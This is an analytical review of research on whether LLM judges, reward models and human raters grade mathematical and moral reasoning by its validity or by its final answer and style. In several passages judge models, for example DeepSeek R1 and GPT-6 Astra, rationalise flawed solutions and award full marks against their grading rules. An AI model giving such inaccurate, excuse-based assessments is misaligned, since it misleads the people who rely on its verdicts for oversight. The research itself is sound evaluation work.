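
Sun and colleagues told their judges to grade solutions from 0 to 3 strictly by the validity of the reasoning. Ignoring the argument is therefore a mistake in this task, as it was in the syllogism experiments of Evans and colleagues.

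The main test set, which Sun and colleagues call VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"), consists of the 1,001 flawed solutions with right answers described earlier. Of these, 256 are circular, 258 use a fact that the question no longer contains, 228 lack a step and 259 have their steps in the wrong order. There are also two control sets of 861 solutions each, one with sound solutions and right answers and the other with flawed solutions and wrong answers. A judge is correct if it gives a sound solution full marks and a flawed one anything less.

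The test covered nine reasoning models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's o1, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5. They did well on both control sets, giving full marks to between 90.5% and 96.6% of the sound solutions and to at most 2.6% of the flawed ones with wrong answers. On the flawed solutions with right answers, their accuracy ranged from 25.2% for o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5, with GPT-5 at 51.6%.

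All nine models accepted similar shares of the sound solutions, so the better ones weren't just stricter. We used the equal-variance formula to calculate *d′*, which measures how well a model tells sound from flawed reasoning when the final answer is right. It is between 0.6 and 1.2 for o1 and between 2.3 and 2.8 for Claude Fable 5.

The next table compares how the argument and the answer affect the share of solutions that received full marks. Most cells give a range derived from the highest and lowest rates among the nine models on the control sets. The last row shows results for 195 people who graded easier problems.

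| Evaluator | Sound instead of flawed reasoning, answer right (points) | Right instead of wrong answer, reasoning flawed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 16–22 | 72–75 |
| GPT-5 | 42–48 | 46–48 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44–50 | 44–46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69–76 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 74–80 | 14–17 |
| People | 58 | 6 |

On these figures, o1's marks depended mostly on the answer and Claude Fable 5's mostly on the argument. Sun and colleagues suggest that some developers may have found ways to improve how models evaluate reasoning. The claim that reasoning models judge by the conclusion would be wrong for the best model they tested.

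The right-hand column probably overstates the effect of the answer, because the two sets of flawed solutions contain different flaws. Those with wrong answers have arithmetic slips, wrong formulas and misread questions, while those with right answers have gaps and shuffled steps, which a judge may find harder to spot or easier to forgive.

### The flaws that judges missed

The nine models mostly caught circular solutions. Many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all did poorly with missing steps. They also did worse on the harder problems from MATH than on those from GSM8K. Sun and colleagues found the same ranking, with the exception of one pair, in three open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect:

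| Flawed solutions caught | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |

How much we can learn from these results depends on whether each flaw is really an error. In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution includes the step 60 − 20 = 40 and gives 25 miles as the distance between the stops, but it omits the subtraction 40 − 15 = 25.

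DeepSeek R1 identified the omission, wrote that the student must have done the calculation internally, and gave full marks. Sun and colleagues describe this as inventing an excuse. But the question contains the 15, and most readers could supply the missing line, so the gap makes the chain less coherent without making it invalid. Every written solution leaves something out, and whether a step is essential depends partly on the reader.

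However, the instructions weaken R1's justification. They list "logical leaps" among the faults that reduce a solution to 1 point, and they reserve 2 points for minor errors. R1 described the omission as minor but still gave 3 points. The other judges also rarely gave 2 points to flawed solutions with right answers, except for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did so 19.9% of the time.

The instructions leave unclear what counts as a leap. Their six worked examples include a shuffled solution and one that invents missing information, but none with a missing step. The open-weight models also received a shorter prompt that told them to mark any solution with logical gaps as incorrect. They still accepted many such solutions, so clearer wording alone may not be enough to make models reject them. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between a judge that missed the gap and one that noticed it but accepted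 the solution anyway.

Shuffled solutions raise a similar problem. One solution, about a man watching a 52-hour show, gave the total for Thursday before the calculation behind it. GPT-5.4 gave the solution full marks, which contradicts the worked example in its instructions. But it had described the order as scrambled and "not ideal", and it gave full marks because it had checked each number and found no logical flaw.

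Accepting solutions with missing premises is harder to excuse, because the answer rests on an invented fact. The three open-weight models accepted 27% to 37% of these solutions. This is the most convincing evidence in the study that models accept bad arguments, because it doesn't depend on how much detail a grader expects.

### People on the same task

The 195 people, all from the United States, each solved three problems and graded nine solutions, three from each set. Sun and colleagues gave them the same marking instructions as the models, plus a 10-cent bonus for every correct response. Half solved problems first and half graded first.

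The models solved 80.8% of the problems. They correctly graded 83.1% of the sound solutions, 80.3% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers and 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers. That last figure is 6.3 points below their solving rate (p < 0.05). Their accuracy was close to chance on solutions with a missing step, as we'd expect if people also disagree about whether leaving out a step is an error.

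Sun and colleagues conclude that people outperform most of the models and show a much smaller gap. The comparison favours people in one respect, because they saw only problems from the easier GSM8K, while the models' overall scores also include MATH. Gemini 3.1 Pro (78.9%) and Claude Fable 5 (83.4%) still scored higher than people.

A small gap isn't always a sign of skill either, since someone who guessed throughout would show no gap. People gave full marks to 19.7% of the solutions with wrong answers, while no model did so for more than 2.6%. So the answer had little effect on the marks people gave partly because they often failed to notice that it was wrong.

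People also spent less time grading a solution than solving a problem, while the models wrote more when they graded flawed solutions than when they solved problems. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the models find evaluation hard. But the grading instructions told the models to go through the solution step by step and justify the mark, which makes a response longer even when the task is easy.

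### Does the right answer cause the mistake?

Sun and colleagues propose that the models have an answer confirmation bias. In their account, a judge model works out its own answer, finds that the solution reaches the same one, and then misses or discounts flaws in the steps. They offer three kinds of evidence for this.

Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, labelled the judges' reasoning chains by whether the judge solved the problem independently or traced the solution's steps, and by whether it missed the flaw, rationalised it or rejected the solution. Judges often solved the problem themselves. They often missed or rationalised flaws when the answer was right, but rationalising largely disappeared when the answer was wrong.

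The labels are rough. People who labelled 100 of the chains agreed with Claude Haiku 5.5 on 73% of the first labels and 75% of the second. Cohen's kappa for the first label is only about 0.45, which we calculated from the published counts.

The definitions also favour the hypothesis. The prompt given to Claude Haiku 5.5 defined an independent solver as one that gets the answer, matches it with the student's "and then glosses over" the student's steps. A judge that solved the problem first and then found the flaw doesn't fit that definition, so some of the link between solving and overlooking comes from the definition itself.

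One of the labelled examples is also debatable. In the problem, a collection of 60 toy vehicles has twice as many cars as trucks, and the circular solution gives the answer as 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks and credited it with an equation that isn't there, which Sun and colleagues count as a rationalisation. But among its invented principles, the solution includes a correct check that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60, even though it never derives the 20.

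A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recomputes at every layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from those numbers. Sun and colleagues trained probes to distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, using the activations at the end of the solution, before the judge had written anything.

Sun and colleagues trained a probe only on solutions that the judge had graded correctly. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe classified 89% of new examples of that kind correctly, but its accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions that the judge had accepted. They infer that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning.

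A simpler explanation is that the probe could have learned to predict the judge's coming verdict, or whatever led to it, because the judge went on to accept every sound solution in the training examples and reject every flawed one. Such a probe would label accepted flawed solutions as sound. The same explanation covers a later result, in which probes were applied while the judge wrote its evaluation. For accepted flawed solutions, the estimated probability that the reasoning was valid rose from about 0.5 to over 0.8 just before the verdict, as we would expect if the probes were tracking the verdict.

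Training on all the solutions avoids this problem. The probe's accuracy on the flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B accepted stayed near chance overall, but the results differed by type of flaw. GPT-oss-20B rejected 22.8% of the shuffled solutions and the probe flagged 84.0%, so at least 61% were accepted by the model but flagged by the probe. For missing premises, the probe did no better than the model, flagging 66.4% while the model rejected 68.2%.

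Sun and colleagues conclude from the shuffled solutions that the model detects the disorder but ignores it when giving its verdict. That seems right, but the reason need not be a bias towards right answers. The probe may pick up the unusual order even if the model doesn't treat it as a fault, much as GPT-5.4 called the order "not ideal" but deducted nothing. When premises were missing, the models seem not to have detected the problem at all.

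In the third test, Sun and colleagues added 1 to the answers of flawed solutions that a judge had accepted, then recorded how often the judge rejected them. In another version, called patching, they left the text alone and replaced only the judge's activations for the answer with those it would have had for the wrong answer. They did this either at every layer or at the single layer where the probe worked best.

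| Accepted solutions that the judge now rejected | Answer text changed | Activations replaced, all layers | Activations replaced, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The reasoning stayed the same, so the answer caused these changes. At least half of the flawed solutions that each judge had accepted would have been rejected without the right answer. Different kinds of flaw can't explain this result, though they could explain the comparison with the control set.

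A solution with a wrong answer deserves a lower mark whatever its reasoning, and a judge can reject it for the answer alone. A rejection after the answer is made wrong therefore doesn't show that the right answer had stopped the judge from seeing the flaw. In one example, GPT-oss-20B accepted a circular simplification of an algebraic expression. After the first coefficient was changed from 21 to 22, it rejected the solution because the coefficient was wrong, and did not mention the circular reasoning.

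A judge can't work out the answer to a question that lacks a necessary fact, so unless it has memorized the original problem, it has no answer of its own to compare with the solution. Yet changing the answer turned 40% to 60% of these acceptances into rejections, and Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between types of flaw. The judges may have rejected these solutions because the new answer contradicted the line above it, rather than because it differed from an answer they had already reached.

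Some judges missed even the altered answer. Qwen3-4B still accepted about half of the solutions. GPT-oss-20B accepted one that gave 10 hours as the time firefighters needed to reach a fundraising goal, when the right answer was 9, and stated that 10 was correct. In such cases, the judge can't have properly checked the stated answer against one it had worked out itself.

The probing and patching experiments require access to activations, so they used only open-weight models. They don't show why Claude Fable 5 still accepts one flawed solution in six, or whether o1 accepts three in four for the same reason as Qwen3-4B.

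### Sound steps with a wrong answer

Sun and colleagues could have controlled for the changed answers by also adding 1 to the answers of the sound solutions. Suppose a judge then rejected 85% of both the sound and the flawed solutions with changed answers. The answer would affect its verdicts equally whether the reasoning was good or bad, and there would be no evidence that a right answer specifically hides flaws. A lower rejection rate for the sound solutions would show that good reasoning partly offsets a wrong answer, as correct steps did in Garcia's factorial experiment.

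The four-point scale is more useful for this comparison than a count of full marks. Neither a sound solution with an altered answer nor a flawed solution deserves full marks, so counting only those would lose most of the information. One worked example in the instructions gives 2 points to a solution with correct reasoning and a slip in the last line. A judge that follows the argument should therefore give about 2 points to the sound solution and fewer to the flawed one, while a judge that looks only at the conclusion should give both the same score.

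Models also produce solutions like these without any editing. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* had one model attempt 160 visual reasoning puzzles, three times each, and asked another model to score its reasoning for understanding of the underlying concept, regardless of the answer. In 38% of the 480 attempts, either the answer was right and the reasoning flawed, or the understanding was sound and the answer wrong. The 38% also includes any mistakes by the judge, which is a serious limitation if judges have as much trouble with flawed reasoning as o1 did.

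### When both answers are right

Another way to stop a judge from relying on the conclusion is to show it two solutions with the same right answer. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (October 2026) used this design to test for what they call fallacy oversight, the tendency to ignore bad reasoning when the result is correct. They mainly tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict and write no explanation.

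The study used 500 questions from mathematics and science datasets, each with two correct responses. In the original pairs, one response was clearer and more coherent than the other. One question asks for the price of a pen that costs $1 less than a magazine, which costs half as much as a $4 book. The less clear response includes the phrases "you slash that in half, and boom" and "a dollar, dude", while the clearer one explains the same calculation in plain sentences.

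GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote the clear response so that its reasoning made no sense but its answer stayed the same. The less clear response was now the better one, so a judge that had preferred the clear response should change its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues measured the share of verdicts that stayed the same and corrected it for random changes. If *R* is the share that stay the same after the rewrite and *C* the share that stay the same when the judge sees the original prompt again, then

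oversight = *R* − (1 − *C*) = *R* + *C* − 1.

For example, if a judge keeps 20% of its verdicts after the rewrite and 98% on repetition, its oversight is 18%.

For the median typed decision model, the probability of preferring the rewritten response fell by an average of 0.83. Both responses had the right answer, so agreement with the conclusion can't explain the drop. Clear wording didn't prevent the shift either, since most of the lost probability went to the less clear response.

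However, the flaws in the rewrites are easy to spot. The prompt specified reasoning "as convoluted and incorrect as possible", and the new solution to the pen problem mentions quantum shopping, unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. It resembles the circular solutions that judges in the other study usually caught, and we can learn little from it about how judges would respond to a missing step or a single false premise.

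It also changed the wording along with the logic. In a separate test by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo was told to rewrite responses in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone without changing the content. When the better response had such a tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. These models can therefore reject a response because of its tone, and some of the 0.83 may reflect the mention of unicorns more than the bad arithmetic.

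## Do reward models score the argument or its form?

A reward model learns from labelled examples rather than from instructions like those researchers gave the LLM judges in the previous sections. Training favours any feature of the examples that helps to predict the labels.

### From a chain to a number

An outcome reward model reads the question *x* and the whole solution *y* and returns one number. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, define the ideal score as a probability:

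*r*(*x*, *y*) = P(*y* is correct | *x*)

Developers collect solutions, label each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and train the reward model to predict the label.

A process reward model estimates this probability for every partial solution, so each step gets a score based on the question and the text up to that point. Researchers then have to combine these scores into one. Suppose three steps score 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90. Xu and colleagues use only the last score, which gives the chain 0.90, while Sun and colleagues use the lowest, which gives it 0.40. With a cut-off of 0.5, the chain would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

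Reward models for chat usually learn from pairs of responses, where someone preferred one response to the other. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response A is preferred to response B is σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), where *r* is a response's score and σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>). Equal scores give 50%, and a score 2 points higher for A gives 88%. Training raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, whatever the reason for the preference.

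None of these labels records why a solution is good. The chain that reached 696 by adding 560 and 136 would get a 1 from anyone who checked only the answer. If right answers in the training data tend to come with complete, orderly working, a reward model can lower its error by giving such working higher scores. Length is a similar cue in preference data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that people chose the longer response 56% to 63% of the time in open datasets, and that reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

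Labels for single steps can have the same fault. Human labels are expensive, so developers often have a language model continue the solution from a given step many times, and use the share of continuations that reach the right answer as that step's label. If a chain contains "29 × 4 = 126" and six of eight continuations correct the error and reach the right answer, the false step gets a label of 0.75, because the label measures how often the model can still reach the answer from that step, not whether the step is valid.

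### Scores without the question

Xu and colleagues tested what reward models depend on by removing or changing parts of the input. They used two Skywork process reward models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and an outcome reward model and a process reward model, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The solutions came from five mathematics datasets, including GSM8K, MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

Four of the edits removed the question, the first half of the steps, the second half of the steps, or everything except the final answer. A fifth replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. The sixth, called shuffling, paired each solution with a question that belonged to another solution. None of the edits changed the order of the steps.

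For one of the Skywork models, a plot shows how far each change to the input moved the score from its original value. Removing the question generally moved the score least. Among the deletions, leaving only the final answer moved it most. Changing the question's numbers moved it more than swapping the question did, especially on GSM8K.

The effect sizes come from a selection test, in which a solver writes several solutions and the reward model picks one. The table gives the average accuracy of the picked solutions on four datasets. We recalculated two averages for Skywork 7B because the published averages don't match the results for the individual datasets.

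| Reward model | No selection | Intact input | No question | First half removed | Second half removed | Another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, 16 solutions | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B, 16 solutions | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| Llama outcome model, 8 solutions | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.6% | 24.0% |
| Llama process model, 8 solutions | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 29.7% | 23.2% |

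Xu and colleagues conclude that the question matters little. The Skywork results fit that conclusion, but selection improved accuracy so little with those models that the differences may be due to chance. On one dataset, Minerva Math, removing the question raised Skywork 7B's accuracy from 39.3% to 41.9%. For the Llama models, removing the question eliminated 29% and 24% of the gain from selection, which does not seem minor.

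Even an unchanged score wouldn't prove that the model ignores the question, because a full solution usually restates it. A reader can work out the question from "2024 was a leap year, so February had 29 days" followed by a multiplication by 24. A model that ignored the question would also give a solution the same score whichever question came with it, but the Llama models lost their whole advantage when the questions were swapped.

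Even a perfect verifier would show that loss, so the loss doesn't by itself support Xu and colleagues' interpretation that reward models check for consistency instead of understanding the problem. If every candidate answers a different question from the one shown, all of them are wrong and there is no reason to pick one over another. Similarly, a correct solution becomes wrong when the numbers in its question change, so its score should fall.

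A better test would use solutions that misread the question but are otherwise sound, such as a correct calculation of the hours in February 2023 when the question asks about something else. Only a reader who has the question can spot the mistake, so a reward model that uses the question should score the solution lower when the question is included than when it is left out.

Removing the second half of a solution also removes the stated answer, as in the studies that Garcia criticised, so the loss of accuracy can't be put down to the missing reasoning alone. A large change in score for the bare answer is also hard to interpret, because it may only reflect a format that looks nothing like the solutions the model learned from.

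### When the wrong response looks better

These edits don't change the style of the prose. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) varied both style and correctness in *RM-Bench*. In one example, a reward model scored a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66.

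RM-Bench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. For each mathematics problem, GPT-4o wrote several solutions, and Liu and colleagues kept one that matched the reference answer and one that didn't. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) from both, and summarised the plain versions. This gives three styles of each response and nine pairings:

| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed and formatted |
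|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model judges a pair of responses correctly if it scores the right one above the wrong one. In easy pairs, the right response has the richer style. In normal pairs, both responses have the same style, and in hard pairs, the wrong response has the richer style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model overall in 2024, scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard pairs, for an average of 70.1%.

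The model scored above the 50% expected from guessing on the normal pairs, so it recognised many right answers. Its accuracy fell to 46.6% on the hard pairs because the richer style outweighed correctness slightly more often than not.

We can estimate the effects of correctness and style with the normal curve we used for *d′*. We assume that correctness gives a response an average lead of *d* and that richer style adds a fixed bonus *s*. Then *z*(accuracy) is *d* + *s* for easy pairs, *d* for normal pairs and *d* − *s* for hard pairs. The published accuracies give 1.23, 0.67 and −0.09. Half the difference between the easy and hard values is *s* = 0.66, close to the *d* of 0.67 from normal pairs, so richer style raised this model's scores about as much as correctness did.

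That average hides large differences between subjects. In mathematics, the model ranked the correct solution above the wrong one in only 28.4% of hard pairs. Of the 20 best models in the test, 13 scored below 50% on hard pairs overall. But one model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, did better on hard pairs (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%).

"Style" in this grid includes some content. The short chat responses have about 40 tokens and the detailed ones 350 to 400, so the short ones must leave out information. Short mathematics solutions average about 320 tokens against 500 for the detailed ones, and may leave out steps. A model that prefers a long wrong solution to a short right one has still failed, but the reason may be that it rewards complete working. The pairings that differ only in formatting would test style more cleanly if their results were reported separately.

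### Later versions of the test

In 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model on a widely used preference dataset and found nearly the same pattern. The model scored 87.6% on easy pairs, 70.6% on normal pairs and 42.4% on hard pairs. They built it on Gemma 2 9B, an older model, so the result is weak evidence about the newest reward models. They report that a series of models trained on 26 million curated pairs is the least affected by length and formatting.

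Giving some training pairs more weight and others less raised accuracy on hard pairs by 14.2 points and lowered it on easy pairs by 14.0. By our formula, the style bonus dropped from 0.67 to 0.23, while the lead for correctness stayed about the same (0.54 before and 0.50 after). The reweighted model depends less on style but is no better at recognising right answers.

*BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test with 1,000 pairs of responses in which the one people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they preferred and had at least as much formatting. The preferred response counts as the better one, though it may not be correct.

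*One Bias After Another* (2026) measures a less visible kind of style, namely how much more likely one language model is to write a given response than a panel of other models is. On average, this measure accounted for about 1% of the variation in how reward models ranked responses, and for 4% to 16% with individual models. These are correlations, so differences in quality could explain some of the association.

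### Right answers with flawed steps

RM-Bench counts a mathematics solution as correct if its final answer is correct, so it can't show whether reward models detect flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Sun and colleagues used their flawed solutions with correct answers to test this in three process reward models and Jev, a decision model that evaluates the whole solution at once.

| Share judged correctly | Range of the four models | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
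|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | 79.3–89.8% | 79.3% |
| Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | 69.5–93.8% | 93.8% |
| Flawed reasoning, right answer | 41.6–67.8% | 67.8% |
| – circular reasoning | 74–91% | 91% |
| – missing step | 18–49% | 49% |

Training on individual steps evidently didn't solve the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was the best of the four at catching flaws, but it rejected a fifth of the sound solutions, more than any of the others. We calculate that its *d′* for telling sound from flawed reasoning when the answer is right is about 1.3, slightly above o1's range and far below Claude Fable 5's.

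This model rejected 49% of the solutions with missing steps but only 20.7% of the sound ones, so it detected some of the gaps. Sun and colleagues describe the 49% as chance level, but random guessing would also reject about half of the sound solutions. Another model rejected only 18% of the solutions with missing steps. It detected few or no gaps, since all four models rejected at least 10% of the sound solutions.

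The reward models also show the same bias towards right answers as LLM judges, but it can't work in quite the same way. The two Qwen process models score each step before they reach the text that follows, so a right answer on the last line can't raise the score of an earlier step. Under the lowest-score rule, it can't cancel a low score either. When the answer was wrong, the average lowest score had dropped below 0.5 before the middle of the solution. The low scores apparently came from errors in the steps, which are more obvious in solutions with wrong answers.

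Right answers could still have influenced the models through their training. Sun and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they did not test. The labels based on continuations may be to blame, because a strong solver can easily fill a gap or reorder jumbled steps, so the step after the gap gets a high label. The models may also give too little weight to earlier text and so accept a step that is valid by itself.

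*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless rewording and changes of length barely moved process reward models' scores, but that the models detected logical errors unevenly. A model can therefore be insensitive to wording and still fail to check the argument. A solution with a missing step still looks like a solution, with calculations in a sensible order and an answer at the end, and a model can reward that pattern regardless of the wording.

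### Rewards that also check the steps

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied in *PRIME* what happens when training rewards depend on the reasoning as well as the answer. Various models responded to 2,500 science and mathematics prompts, and annotators found that 17% of the responses reached the right answer through a flawed derivation, which the paper calls a lucky guess.

They trained two base models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with reinforcement learning. The evaluator was GPT-OSS-120B, a prompted language model whose verdict served as the reward. In one condition, a response earned 1 if its answer was right. In the other, it earned 1 only if the answer was right and the evaluator also judged the derivation sound. The figures are accuracies after training:

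| Test | 8B, answer only | 8B, answer and steps | 14B, answer only | 14B, answer and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.0% | 29.6% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.7% | 22.4% | 21.6% | 30.7% |
| Beyond-AIME | 7.9% | 10.9% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.2% | 45.5% | 45.2% | 50.7% |
| SuperGPQA | 26.9% | 31.0% | 41.3% | 31.6% |
| MATH-500 | 83.2% | 86.4% | 85.0% | 91.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.9% | 66.1% | 68.9% | 69.6% |
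| Average | 37.1% | 41.7% | 43.2% | 47.1% |

Checking the steps helped in 13 of the 14 comparisons. In the other, the 14B model fell by almost 10 points on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge. Wang, Guo and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvements as consistent.

The evaluator didn't have to be very good at catching lucky guesses. It caught only 46% of those in the PRIME benchmark, a set of 2,530 solutions with expert labels. That figure probably understates its ability, because Wang, Guo and colleagues kept only solutions on which the same model gave conflicting verdicts over eight attempts. Four models built specially for verification caught 5% to 12% of the lucky guesses.

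They also trained the base models with five evaluators. An evaluator's accuracy on PRIME, where a solution counts as correct only if both the answer and the derivation are right, predicted the trained models' average scores very well (*R*² of 0.94 for the 8B model and 0.92 for the 14B model). Accuracy at judging the answer alone predicted them less well (0.55 and 0.44, by our calculation). This suggests that judging derivations well matters in its own right. But five evaluators are very few, and the ones that judged derivations better were mostly larger models, whose size may have helped in other ways.

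The tests in the table score only final answers, so the gains don't show directly that the trained models reason more soundly. To show that, experts would have to count the lucky guesses in the models' responses after each kind of training. Researchers could also withhold rewards from as many right answers as the evaluator rejected, but choose them at random. If the gains disappeared, they must have depended on which solutions the evaluator rejected, not just on a stricter reward.

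## What do people respond to when they check a model's reasoning?

People who read a model's reasoning often already have an opinion about its conclusion, as the participants in the syllogism experiments did. Park and colleagues used moral scenarios, which most people also have opinions about. Each of the 800 participants, all US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, read one reasoning chain and answered three questions in a fixed order. They first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the model's verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

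| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people noticed the contradictions and invented details, but fewer than half noticed the omissions. Leaving out a step raised the share of people who reported an error by only 24 percentage points, since 15.5% reported one even in a clean chain. Omissions lowered agreement by just 0.2 and trust by 0.4. Park and colleagues suggest that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. The people who graded mathematics solutions for Sun and colleagues also did badly at spotting missing steps, so the difficulty isn't limited to moral questions.

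Omissions also seem to be common. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the flaws in chains that six models wrote for 200 scenarios, and they report omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the chains. But in a smaller check, GPT-5.2 found errors of any kind in only 19% to 26% of its own chains, so the higher percentages may be the share of errors that were omissions rather than the share of chains that contained one.

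### Argument and verdict

The table above averages over verdicts that matched the benchmark's label and verdicts that didn't. An appendix gives the results separately:

| Reasoning | Reported an error: matching / other verdict | Agreement: matching / other verdict | Trust: matching / other verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% / 27% | 5.86 / 2.54 | 4.45 / 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% / 48% | 5.15 / 2.81 | 3.72 / 1.98 |
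| Contradiction | 55% / 82% | 4.62 / 2.45 | 3.10 / 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% / 78% | 4.68 / 2.07 | 3.02 / 1.43 |

To compare these results with the syllogism data, we averaged the three flaws and calculated how many people reported no error:

| Reported no error | Matching verdict | Other verdict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean reasoning** | 96% | 73% | 84.5% |
| **Flawed reasoning** | 54% | 31% | 42.5% |
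| **Average** | 75% | 52% | |

The quality of the reasoning made a difference of 42 percentage points, and the verdict made a difference of 23. In the syllogism experiments, the conclusion had the larger effect, at 47 points compared with 32 for validity. An obvious contradiction is easier to spot than an invalid syllogism, so this contrast doesn't show that people have become more logical. For omissions alone, the reasoning and the verdict had similar effects, at 24 and 20 points.

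In Park and colleagues' study, people were readier to report an error when the verdict didn't match the benchmark, whether or not the chain contained one. They missed 54% of flaws when the verdict matched and 31% when it didn't, but they also reported far fewer errors in clean chains when it matched. Flaws raised the rate of reported errors by about 42 points with either verdict. Park and colleagues conclude that people often overlook flaws when they agree with the outcome, but in terms of signal detection theory, the results look more like a change in criterion than a loss of sensitivity.

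Some of those complaints about clean chains may have been justified. The two verdicts on a scenario need different arguments, and an argument for the less popular verdict may rest on a moral premise that readers reject. Such a chain would still count as clean if it had no gap, contradiction or invented detail, so a participant's answer that it contained an error would be counted as a false alarm.

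The verdict mattered more for the agreement ratings, as we'd expect, since the question asks about the verdict. Averaged over all the reasoning conditions, a matching verdict raised agreement by 2.6 points on the seven-point scale. Flaws lowered agreement by only 0.1 points when the verdict didn't match, but by about 1.0 when it did, so a bad argument weakened support even for a conclusion most people shared.

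### Why agreement and trust rise together

Agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82 across participants, and Park and colleagues call agreement the most dominant factor influencing trust. The correlation can't establish that, because the verdict itself raised or lowered both ratings, which would make them correlated even if agreement had no effect on trust.

Even if agreement and trust were unrelated among people who saw the same type of reasoning with the same type of verdict, the differences between those groups would produce a correlation of about 0.5 across all participants. We estimated this from the published averages and confidence intervals.

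Other shared causes could account for the rest. Someone who likes AI systems may give high ratings on both questions, and someone who prefers the middle of a scale may choose it both times. The questions are also close in meaning, because a person who has seen only one judgment has little other evidence to use when asked about similar ones.

It is still plausible that people trust a system more when they agree with its verdict. To test this, an experimenter could keep the model's text the same and give half the participants an extra fact that changes which verdict seems right. If their trust in the system then fell, the chain's wording and reasoning couldn't be the cause.

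The same problem affects a second comparison. Among people who read flawed chains, those who reported an error gave average ratings of 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust, compared with 4.08 and 3.12 for those who reported none. Park and colleagues take this to mean that people who miss an error keep relying on the system as though the chain were sound. But people who saw an unpopular verdict were more likely to report an error and less likely to agree. We calculate that this alone would produce about 0.6 of the 0.8-point gap in agreement, but only 0.4 of the 1.1-point gap in trust. Noticing a flaw may therefore have reduced trust in the system more than agreement with the verdict.

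Park and colleagues also count how often a person missed a flaw and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher. For omissions, the rate is 27.5% in the main text, but in the appendix it is 42% with matching verdicts and 35% with the others. Any average of the appendix figures would fall between 35% and 42%, so at least one of the three figures is wrong. Omissions were the worst case in both sets of figures.

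### Confident and hedged wording

Of the people who read hedged chains, 50.4% reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral chains and 40.5% for confident ones. Average agreement stayed between 3.70 and 3.85, and trust between 2.56 and 2.70. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording reduces scrutiny without changing agreement or trust.

People reported flaws about 10 percentage points less often in confident chains than in hedged ones, with a margin of error of about 9 points. These rates appear to include the clean chains, because their average of 46% is close to the 48% for all chains and well below the 58% for flawed ones. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports. The effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording did make people miss some real flaws. Determining whether it also made them worse at telling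 flawed chains from clean ones would require comparing false alarms for confident and hedged chains.

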